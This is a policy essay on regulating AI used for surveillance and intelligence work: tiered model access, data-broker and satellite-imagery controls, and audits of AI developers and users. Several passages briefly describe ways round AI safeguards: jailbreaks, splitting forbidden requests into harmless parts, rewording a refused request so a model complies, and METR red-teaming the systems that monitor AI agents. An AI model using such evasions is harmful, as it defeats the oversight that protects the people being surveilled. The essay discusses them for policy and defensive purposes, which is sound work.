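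Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, Constellation Research reported in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the next day. The company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer would struggle to turn that statement into a test it could prepare for. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its AI, which made it harder for outsiders to tell a security decision from a bargaining move.

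The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to users the government had approved, according to Semafor. Roughly 20 customers received it first, and the general release followed on 9 July. This was closer to how tiers should work, since a small group got access first and everyone else followed within weeks. But the public never learned what the government had wanted to find out during the delay, or whether it found out.

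### Who counts as a trusted partner

Under the order, the purpose of trusted partners is to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might need covered models. The order sets no criteria for choosing among applicants.

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which companies got access to their models through their cybersecurity partner programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had taken over that choice, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One source said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of approving companies.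 A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes government approval of the two partner lists as already required. The denial and the anonymous accounts may both be accurate, because a company that has just had two products shut down may treat a request as an instruction.

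Whitelist membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Allied governments also want to know how the controls will apply to them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that strategic partners should help shape the controls rather than have them imposed.

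Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. It was still unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. During the review period, developers would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. The limit on employees' access is unusual and sensible, because a developer's staff may be able to use an unreleased model for months before any outside customer is vetted.

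The framework exempts open-weight models, but officials told industry representatives that they were considering a change (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). On 10 September the framework was still secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A coalition from left and right wanted it published (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). In October the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for verifiable evidence in place of trust in institutions (*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The government can therefore restrict who uses a model early, while most potential applicants do not know the rules for getting access.

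### Whether the scheme reaches automated intelligence

The order's benchmark measures hacking skill, so a model that was mediocre at finding software flaws but excellent at working out who wrote an anonymous post could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

The gap is probably smaller for the largest models, because a general-purpose model good enough at hacking to be designated will probably also be a capable analyst. But the scheme would cover such a model only because of its hacking ability, and only before release. Once the model is on general sale, the order places no condition on using it to identify people. The scheme would also miss many of the cheaper systems that threaten private individuals, such as the agent that Lermen and colleagues tried on Hacker News users. A company could build and sell a similar service using an older or open-weight model, and neither would need to be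 state of the art.

The order's criminal provision doesn't fill the gap. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and nobody in the Tarn Optics example broke into anything.

The phrase "national security risks" in the August framework might cover strategic intelligence analysis. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classified thresholds give the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. Developers of analysis software and privacy campaigners therefore can't be sure whether the framework covers such software.

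Officials also have reasons not to close the gap. A companion memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as the Congressional Research Service notes. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, itself uses AI for intelligence work. The scheme gives intelligence agencies earlier access to models, but one designed to address surveillance would have to put conditions on that access.

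Even with a broader benchmark, giving trusted partners early access would still be a problem. Early access works in cybersecurity because defenders can find and patch flaws before attackers get the same model. People have few comparable ways to protect information they have already revealed. An agency with early access could find and remove some traces of its own officers. A dissident with early access could do the same, but dissidents are unlikely to be trusted partners, and a trusted partner may use the model to look them up.

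### Arguments over tiers

Access tiers let a provider leave translation and summarising open to all while slowing down searches of whole populations. The provider can also reverse an access decision that proves wrong, which nobody can do after publishing a model's weights. Applications for access and usage logs also give a regulator early evidence of who wants the restricted capabilities and why.

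Most critics of the American scheme object to how the government runs it. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her alongside complaints from the industry. The administration could reply that testing for hacking skill takes expertise and secrets that the NSA has and a civilian agency lacks. That is a good reason for the NSA to run the test, but a civilian agency could still receive the scores and decide in public who gets access. Trahan's case is even stronger for intelligence uses, because university researchers have already tested several of the relevant skills on public data.

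Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" conducted in private. The Fable 5 shutdown makes that description hard to dismiss. The government could remedy this by dropping the reviews or by licensing openly, with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic leans towards open licensing, since it accepted in its statement on the shutdown that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations attacked the current arrangement as "secret, voluntary rules" in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

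Nolan reports that smaller labs making open-weight models fear losing customers to closed models that carry an implied government seal of approval, even though the framework exempts the labs' own models from review.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, argued that restrictions would make the United States lose the AI race because other countries won't follow its rules. He was reacting to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July that largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. His objection is persuasive once an open-weight model can do the same job as a restricted American one, because the restriction then mainly burdens people who obey it. The objection is weaker against limits on data and volume, because someone who wants to search a million people with a downloaded model still needs records about them and computers to process those records.

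Shevlane expected the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane also doubted that releasing a model to everyone spreads power evenly, since an employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system on the boss. Structured access might even keep AI from governments that would use it for repression, though the events of 2026 make this less likely. A government that chooses the users is unlikely to exclude itself, and a company that refuses the government may have its other products put under review.

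### How tiers fail

Approved users can sell their access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, some of them working through illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Identity checks at sign-up don't stop someone who later buys the login. A resold account may be active at all hours, from scattered places, on subjects unrelated to each other or to the registered purpose. A large newsroom's account can look much the same, so a provider should ask the account holder about the activity before cutting off access.

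Users can also split a forbidden request into harmless parts. Lermen and colleagues saw this weakness in attempts to block deanonymisation. The pattern shows only over time, as many small requests converge on one person. A provider that keeps histories may notice it, but a user who spreads the work over several providers can avoid leaving a full history with any of them. Jailbreaks are another way around the restrictions. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent them all, and relies on making them narrow or expensive and watching for those that succeed. Tiers are likely to work best against users who are careless or need high volumes, while a patient person with one target will often get through.

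Exclusion is harder to notice than misuse. A provider may hear about a resold account from its victims, but nobody reports it when a small newsroom gives up halfway through an application. The regulator has to look for exclusion by publishing approval rates, waiting times and the number of abandoned applications for each kind of applicant. If every government department gets access and most freelance reporters do not, the checks are probably measuring how well applicants handle paperwork rather than the risk they pose. The American scheme publishes none of these figures, and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute notes that the public cannot judge whether its benchmarks are relevant.

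### Three tiers for intelligence uses

An access scheme designed for AI that automates intelligence work would sort uses by whom they affect and on what scale, rather than by how well the model can hack. The limits below are illustrative.

| Tier | Uses | Who qualifies | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Analysing governments, large companies, places and events; translating and summarising | Anyone with an account | No ready-made tools for identifying private people; a low cap on searches for named individuals; logs kept for 30 days |
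| Vetted | Identifying or locating particular people in a defined investigation | Newsrooms, freelance reporters, researchers, human rights groups, police, firms with a legal duty to check clients | Checked identity; a registered case; up to 100 people a month; sealed logs kept for two years; an independent appeal within 14 days |
| Restricted | Searching whole populations, or joining records about people whom nobody is investigating | Public bodies with explicit legal authority; approved research projects | A measured error rate for that population; outside audit; no action against anyone on a match alone; permission that lapses after 12 months |

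Under these rules, anyone could ask a model what the satellite pictures and planning application suggest about Tarn Optics. Identifying the owners of the phones that travelled to the test range would require a registered case. Doing the same for the employees of every firm in the industry would fall in the restricted tier, for which most companies could not qualify. The developer's own staff would need the same permissions as customers, including for unreleased models.

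The vetted tier would cause the most arguments. Reporters have good reason not to register an investigation with the government they are investigating. An independent panel with members from the press and universities could decide who qualifies, and the provider could hold the case file under seal. Police in the tier would gain no new legal power and would still need any warrant the law requires. The panel would make mistakes, such as admitting some private investigators who pose as researchers, but the monthly limit would keep the damage smaller than in the restricted tier.

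The open tier would still let some harmful lookups through, as today's products do. Removing the ready-made tools would stop people who try once and give up, and the cap would slow a blackmailer working through a list. Tightening the tier much further would mean refusing ordinary questions about people, such as whether a builder has good reviews.

Each year, the regulator would run its threshold test on the best open-weight model, using the same data. If that model passed, the restrictions on comparable commercial models would lapse, and only the limits on data and volume would remain.

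## Controls on the data that the models analyse

Limits on data can still work after limits on models have failed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people download it, and every copy keeps its full ability. But a model reveals little about a private person unless someone supplies records about that person. A downloaded model would probably contain no information about an engineer at Tarn Optics. Someone who gave it the engineer's phone locations and a few years of social media posts might learn where the engineer lives and when the house is empty. Whoever holds such records can still delete them, ration them or refuse to sell them.

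### Location records for sale

Many phone apps collect their users' locations to forecast the weather or choose advertisements. Some of these records reach data brokers, companies that gather personal information and resell it. The files usually list an advertising number for each phone instead of a name. This gives little protection, because the locations can show where a phone's owner lives and works, and few people share both a home and a workplace. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues found in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users.

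No general federal law in the United States forbids brokers from selling personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases against individual brokers. In December 2024 it announced a settlement barring the broker Gravy Analytics from selling records of visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, except for some national security and law enforcement uses. A month later, hackers broke into Gravy's stored location data.

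Maryland and Oregon ban the sale of precise location data. With a single request, California residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their personal data, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026.

A ban on selling data still lets a company analyse its own records and sell the conclusions. For example, a broker could keep its location data and sell customers a list of people who probably work on military contracts. AI makes this service cheap to run, so a ban needs to cover inferences as well as the underlying data.

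### What agencies may buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have interpreted the ruling as applying to records they demand, not records they buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Congress this interpretation in 2021, when it disclosed that it bought phone-location data that included Americans. It had searched the data on Americans five times in two and a half years. A supervisor can review five searches, but if an AI system consulted the same data in every inquiry, it would run thousands, too many for a supervisor to review.

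The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, whose 2023 version contained a similar ban, was reintroduced in 2026. It has become part of the dispute over renewing Section 702, the law on warrantless collection of foreigners' communications. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging Congress to pass it in August, in *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026).

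A government that buys personal data has the power to arrest people, which an advertiser buying the same data lacks. Defenders of these purchases correctly point out that a ban would leave the government knowing less than an advertiser. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) adds that a government could train models on purchased records and use the models to automate coercive decisions. It suggests limiting the purposes for which companies may pass personal data to intelligence users.

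A ban on buying data would also have to cover paying for searches of it. If a contractor keeps the records and an agency pays it to search them, the agency learns the same things without buying the data.

### Sales to foreign adversaries

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data, in force since April 2025, bars American companies and individuals from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers linked to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A data set counts as "bulk" if it covers the precise location of more than 1,000 devices in 12 months, the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people, or combinations of ordinary identifiers for more than 100,000 people. The rule sets no minimum for location data about listed government sites. It applies even if names have been removed from the data.

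A company can still hire staff or suppliers linked to those countries if it meets security requirements. It can also sell data to buyers elsewhere if the contract forbids resale to the six countries. It must report any known or suspected breach of that ban within 14 days. A separate 2024 law forbids brokers to transfer any quantity of sensitive data to four of the countries, or to companies those four control.

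Both laws depend on the seller knowing who the buyer is. Twenty front companies could each buy records on 900 phones and together hold records on 18,000, while each broker would see only one small order from an unfamiliar firm. The rule forbids such evasion, but someone has to notice it. The rule also exempts material that is already public, such as the forum posts that Lermen and colleagues used to identify people, and it protects only Americans. In 2024 the German outlets netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany as a free sample from an American broker, and used them to follow people who worked at intelligence sites.

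### Copying from websites

Platforms limit copying by requiring a login, capping the number of pages a visitor can open, and charging for bulk access. American law gives them modest help. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping (automatically copying) public web pages probably does not break the main anti-hacking law. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping by someone who was not logged in.

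European data protection law applies to scraped personal data, but enforcing it abroad is difficult. In 2024 the Dutch regulator imposed a €30.5 million fine on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search service from scraped photographs. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

Like quotas on model access, scraping limits hinder bulk collection far more than they hinder a search for one person. An AI agent that reads 40 of that person's posts looks like an ordinary visitor. Some site operators don't want limits. Hacker News, for example, offers its archive to anyone.

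The limits also affect researchers. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that newsrooms used to trace how posts spread. The EU's Digital Services Act partly remedies this by requiring the largest platforms to give researchers access to some data.

The holder of a sensitive archive could apply Shevlane's idea of structured access to its data by answering approved questions without handing over the archive. A patient customer could still reconstruct parts of it from the answers, whereas a bulk export would reveal everything at once.

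### Personal data inside the models

Khlaaf and colleagues at the AI Now Institute and the messaging organisation Signal argued in October 2024 that restrictions on files may be pointless if the models already contain the data. They thought the debate over AI and security had focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and therefore on reporting duties for models trained with a lot of computing power and limits on publishing model weights. Neither remedy addresses surveillance and targeting, the military uses that already affect civilians.

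One paper argues that existing controls already cover most of the hardware and software in an AI system, and that its training data distinguishes it from other systems. For commercial models, this data includes personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Attackers can recover some of it by querying a model, so keeping the weights secret does not protect the data. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" a record can make it possible to reconstruct that record. Export limits on personal data are therefore incomplete if a foreign service can use a model trained on the same data. The paper concludes that policymakers must consider removing personal data from training sets, and that military systems may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

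The paper is right that a threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to surveillance. It is less convincing about how surveillance systems get their information. Extraction attacks recover only fragments of a model's training data. In a 2023 study of image generators that the paper cites, Carlini and colleagues tried the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in one model's training data and recovered about a hundred. Such an attack is unlikely to work for a private person who appears on only a handful of web pages.

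Most of the systems in this field look people up when someone asks. Lermen's agent searched the web, and Zhang and Zhang's stylometry system depended on its library of articles. In one of the paper's own examples, someone connected smart glasses to a face-search service, which returned links to web pages, and a language model used them to infer a stranger's name and job. Deleting the stranger's data from the model's training set would have made almost no difference. The Israeli targeting systems that the paper discusses, such as Lavender, relied on personal data collected for targeting and are not general-purpose models.

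Cleaning the training data would still help in some cases. A model may have memorised a page that its subject has since taken down, and a downloaded model can reproduce it with no record of who asked. This risk is greater for prominent people. But a model trained without any home addresses could still read a file of them. Its ability to compare writing styles comes from huge amounts of ordinary prose, which no developer could remove without making the model useless.

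The paper's recommendation to restrict the flow of personal data is therefore stronger than its recommendation on training sets. The paper also objected that the 2024 executive order behind the Justice Department's rule did not cover models. The rule partly addresses this, as one of its examples treats selling access to a chatbot as a sale of data if the company knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the bulk personal data it was trained on.

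### Satellite images and a rule that loosens with the market

Rules on data face the same timing problem as rules on models, because a restriction can outlive its purpose once other sellers offer the same data. The American rules for licensing private imaging satellites, issued in 2020, address this by sorting each satellite system according to what customers can already buy. In explaining the rules in the Federal Register (2020), the Commerce Department reasoned that national security is best served if American companies keep leading the market. The table is based on the text in force in August 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020).

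| Tier | Who already offers comparable images | What the government can require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers without a US licence, such as foreign companies | Standard conditions only |
| 2 | Only sellers with a US licence | Standard conditions, plus obedience to temporary orders to limit collecting or distributing images |
| 3 | Nobody | Everything in Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

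Two products are "comparable" if one is a market substitute for the other, judged by factors such as sharpness, how often the satellite passes and the time of day. Images that only governments can get do not count as "available".

The restrictions loosen in two ways. When foreign companies catch up, the Commerce Department moves the American system to a lower tier and the extra conditions no longer apply. It can't move a system up again unless the operator asks to change its licence. The special Tier 3 conditions also expire. They last at most a year from when the government first gets usable data from the system, with two possible extensions of a year each. After that, they end unless the secretary of defense or the secretary of state personally requests and justifies a further extension.

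The first set of Tier 3 conditions expired on 19 July 2023, and the government removed 39 of them, according to Breaking Defense (2023). ExecutiveGov reported that companies could then photograph and sell images of more than 99% of the Earth's surface.

The rules have weak points. Someone has to judge whether a foreign product is a substitute. For Tier 3, the Commerce Department asks six questions, including whether the risk is specific and whether a milder measure would be enough, but it must accept the Defense and State Departments' answers as final. An operator can appeal against its tier unless the decision involves military or foreign affairs.

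The bigger weakness became clear in 2026, when the government obtained far broader restrictions by asking for them. On 28 February, the day the war with Iran began, the satellite company Planet Labs imposed a 96-hour delay on sharp images of the Middle East for customers outside government, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked Space Force Document Reveals Pentagon Guidance to Satellite Firms*. On 9 March it told customers it was extending the delay to 14 days and would also apply it to nearby military bases and "existing conflict zones", Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) reported. On 4 April, Planet said it would withhold the images indefinitely because the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

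In an email quoted by the Free Press Journal, Planet described the request as voluntary and said it expected the policy to last until the end of the conflict. A voluntary request has no expiry date, and there is no order to appeal. It can also cover systems in any tier, including Tier 1, to which the formal orders do not apply. Companies have reason to agree because the US government is their largest customer. Vantor, a competitor, also limited access but denied that the government had asked it to, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

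The government worried that Iran would use the pictures to target American forces. A short delay is a reasonable response, since ships and aircraft move within hours. An indefinite delay is harder to defend, though fresh pictures of a damaged base could help Iran decide whether to strike it again. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, as saying that Chinese and other suppliers soon offered pictures of the same places. Under the 2020 rules, such competition is a reason to relax a restriction.

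Not every foreign supplier filled the gap. Kelevitch (2026) reports in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that, by mid-July, European export controls had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington.

Limits on satellite images hurt reporters more than they hurt Iran. In the first days of the war, newsrooms used such images to investigate a missile strike that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, and concluded that an American missile was probably responsible. By May, the *Washington Post* was counting damage to American bases from pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media. It located 128 of the pictures and checked 109 against blurrier images from a European public satellite programme, Kelevitch writes. It counted at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. The method was careful, but Iran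 had chosen which pictures to release.

Planet had restored part of its Middle East coverage by late November. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, Militarnyi reports. The plan could close the loophole by requiring expiry dates and published reasons for informal requests, as for formal conditions, or it could make the informal pressure permanent.

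A regulator of personal data could copy the expiry dates and the burden of proof. The availability test transfers less well. Restricting pictures of an airbase is meant to keep them from an adversary, so it is useless once the adversary can buy them elsewhere. Records of a person's movements have many possible buyers, and a restriction on selling them can still stop some of those buyers when another seller exists. For example, a jealous former partner willing to pay an American website might never find a foreign one. A second seller of records about private people adds to the harm and does not justify lifting the restriction on the first.

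### Old copies, foreign sellers and reporters

Critics of data controls say they come too late. Brokers have sold location files for years, and buyers can keep copies indefinitely. States have also stolen large amounts of data, which rules on sales cannot recover. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with taking the names, birth dates and social security numbers of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

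Data loses value as it ages, while a model keeps its capabilities. If a tenth of people move house each year, about 59% of the home addresses in a file will still be right after five years. Records of people's movements become outdated much faster for anyone who wants to know where a person is now. Birth dates and DNA do not change, however, and an old file can still show who met whom. A new ban on data sales therefore does most for people who have recently moved, changed jobs or begun to need protection, and least for people whose secrets concern past events.

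Limits on data sales are harder to apply to foreign brokers. Advertising auctions send details of a phone to many companies at once, some of them abroad, so a foreign firm can collect data without ever dealing with an American seller. Limits on what apps and phones collect would affect more brokers than limits on sales, because a broker in any country can resell only what phones have sent out. Limits on collection would also cost app makers money, which is one reason legislators have mostly preferred to regulate brokers.

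People who investigate abuses rely on the same supply of data. Bellingcat used leaked phone metadata to identify Navalny's poisoners, and the German reporters could show how exposed intelligence staff were only because a broker gave them the file. A ban without exceptions would have made their work illegal while the trade they exposed moved elsewhere. An exception for journalism would help, but brokers can't easily tell a reporter from someone posing as one. It may be better to ban the business of selling bulk files and let reporters who receive such files analyse them and publish what matters. Reporters could then no longer buy the data and would depend on leaks and free samples, as many already do.

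## Audits of developers and users

Providers and customers both have reasons to overlook breaches of the limits on models and data, so someone independent has to check for them. "Audit" can mean three different checks, and an AI company can pass two of them while a customer uses its model to track a former spouse.

### Capabilities, safeguards and use

A capability audit measures what a model can do, using tests like the threshold tests described earlier. In 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 this way.

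A safeguards audit checks whether the developer's protections work. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its published work.

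A use audit examines what customers did with the system. The list includes no use audits, although they are the only kind that shows surveillance misuse directly.

Suppose a security consultancy uses a commercial model to investigate the engineers at Tarn Optics. A capability audit would find that the model can link anonymous accounts to names. A safeguards audit might find that the model refuses a blunt request to do this but complies with a milder one. Neither audit would reveal that the consultancy had sent the milder request 40 times in March. An auditor could find that in the provider's logs, but would need the consultancy's own files to learn which client wanted the names and why.

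A use audit may have to cover the customer as well as the provider. If an official refuses someone a visa because of a false match, the provider sees only the query and the answer, while the refusal is recorded in the agency's files. Where those files are secret, bodies such as inspectors general and judicial commissioners have to check them.

The other two kinds of audit still help. A capability audit helps auditors decide which abuses to look for. A safeguards audit can show whether the logs are complete, which matters because logs with no sign of abuse are weak evidence of proper use if customers can switch the logging off.

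### Scope and standard

The company being audited usually negotiates the audit's scope, because it hires the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the warning is sound. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

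A company might want an audit of intelligence uses to exclude government customers, customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep logs, and accounts sold through resellers. Much of the risk could lie with these groups. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has little reason to insist on including them, and the report can look thorough without them. A regulator could set a minimum scope and require the report to list every exclusion on its first page.

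An audit's standard determines what counts as a violation. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing the risk that people lose control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could prove false (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

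This difficulty is smaller in audits of use, because an auditor can check a log against a rule such as "no identifying private people without a registered case". Some entries will need judgement, for instance about whether a village councillor is a private person, but most will not.

A company that writes its own audit standard may well promise a procedure rather than a result. The auditor then confirms that staff review suspicious accounts but may never check whether they have closed any. Industry standards have a related weakness. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a startup called AIUC drew up an audit framework with help from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. These contributors sell or buy AI, unlike the people whom a customer might use it to look up.

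### Access to evidence and staff

The company also decides what the auditor may see, unless a law does. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that an auditor with good access can learn a lot, but that little of it may reach the public. The work concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not surveillance, but an audit of how AI is used would raise the same problems.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

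METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

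Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version to work out that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

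Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not a meaningful check, because METR is too small, has close social ties to the industry and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

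There is evidence against part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) wrote in a published review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Money doesn't seem to be the problem either, since METR had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw the access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October, but this is also Anthropic's decision. A legal right of access would fix this. A regulator could also read the unredacted report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly suggests that Congress should read it.

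Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

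The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies said. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. In either case, colleagues may become more careful about what they say, and an auditor could not know what they chose not to mention.

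To reduce doubt, companies could agree in writing, before an audit starts, on what staff may tell the auditor and through which channel. The law could also protect those conversations. California law protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator.

### What a sample can prove

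No auditor can read every query, so someone has to choose which ones to examine. Suppose customers send a provider 10 million queries in a year, and an auditor reads 3,000 of them at random and finds no violations.

An auditor might read a random sample of 3,000 records from 10 million queries and find no violations. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 10,000 violations among the 10 million queries. The limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean records, so lowering the maximum to 100 violations would take about 300,000 clean records. At two minutes each, reading 3,000 records takes 100 hours, while reading 300,000 takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's work.

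The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. An auditor who recognises only half of them would have to double the limit, to 20,000. Missed violations are a real concern in surveillance, because a user can split a search into several questions, and one of them may be only about which gyms near a certain street open at six.

Misuse is easier to recognize when auditors sample whole accounts instead of individual queries. Suppose 20,000 accounts send 500 queries each, and one account belongs to a stalker. A random sample of 3,000 queries has a 14% chance of including any of the stalker's, and a single query may look innocent. A random sample of 3,000 accounts has a 15% chance of including the stalker's, but the auditor would then see all 500 queries together. But those 3,000 accounts contain 1.5 million queries, so software would have to screen them first.

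Targeted sampling can find more violations than random sampling. Suppose 5,000 of the 10 million queries are violations. A random sample of 3,000 would contain one or two on average, and would have a 22% chance of containing none. Now suppose software flags 50,000 queries with warning signs, such as repeated questions about one private person, and 2,000 of the violations are among them. If the auditor reads 3,000 of the flagged queries, about 120 will be violations.

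Those 120 cases are more useful to anyone trying to stop the abuse, but they are much weaker evidence about customers in general. The estimated violation rate among flagged queries is 4%, and applying it to all 10 million queries would give 400,000 violations, 80 times the true number. The targeted sample also excludes the 3,000 violations that the software missed. A company could exploit either method, by citing a clean random sample as proof of good behaviour or by dismissing a bad targeted one as unrepresentative.

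An auditor can draw both samples and report them separately. In this example, the targeted sample would give an estimate of roughly 1,650 to 2,350 violations among flagged queries. If 3,000 random unflagged queries contained no violations, which would happen about 40% of the time, there could still be almost 10,000 violations among the other unflagged queries.

If the company draws the sample of records, an auditor it pays may never ask what was left out. The auditor can check for omissions by opening a few ordinary accounts without telling the company, sending some forbidden requests, and seeing whether they appear in the logs. Records may also be deleted before the audit. An auditor who visited once a year and relied on Anthropic's 30-day records for Fable 5 would see about 8% of the year.

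### Findings, publication and correction

The company normally comments on a draft of the auditor's findings. It may argue that 40 lookups of Tarn's engineers were one customer's mistake and don't belong in the summary. An auditor it pays might agree and overlook a pattern across several customers. If the auditor had to send the regulator both the first draft and the final report, the company would find it harder to have a finding quietly softened.

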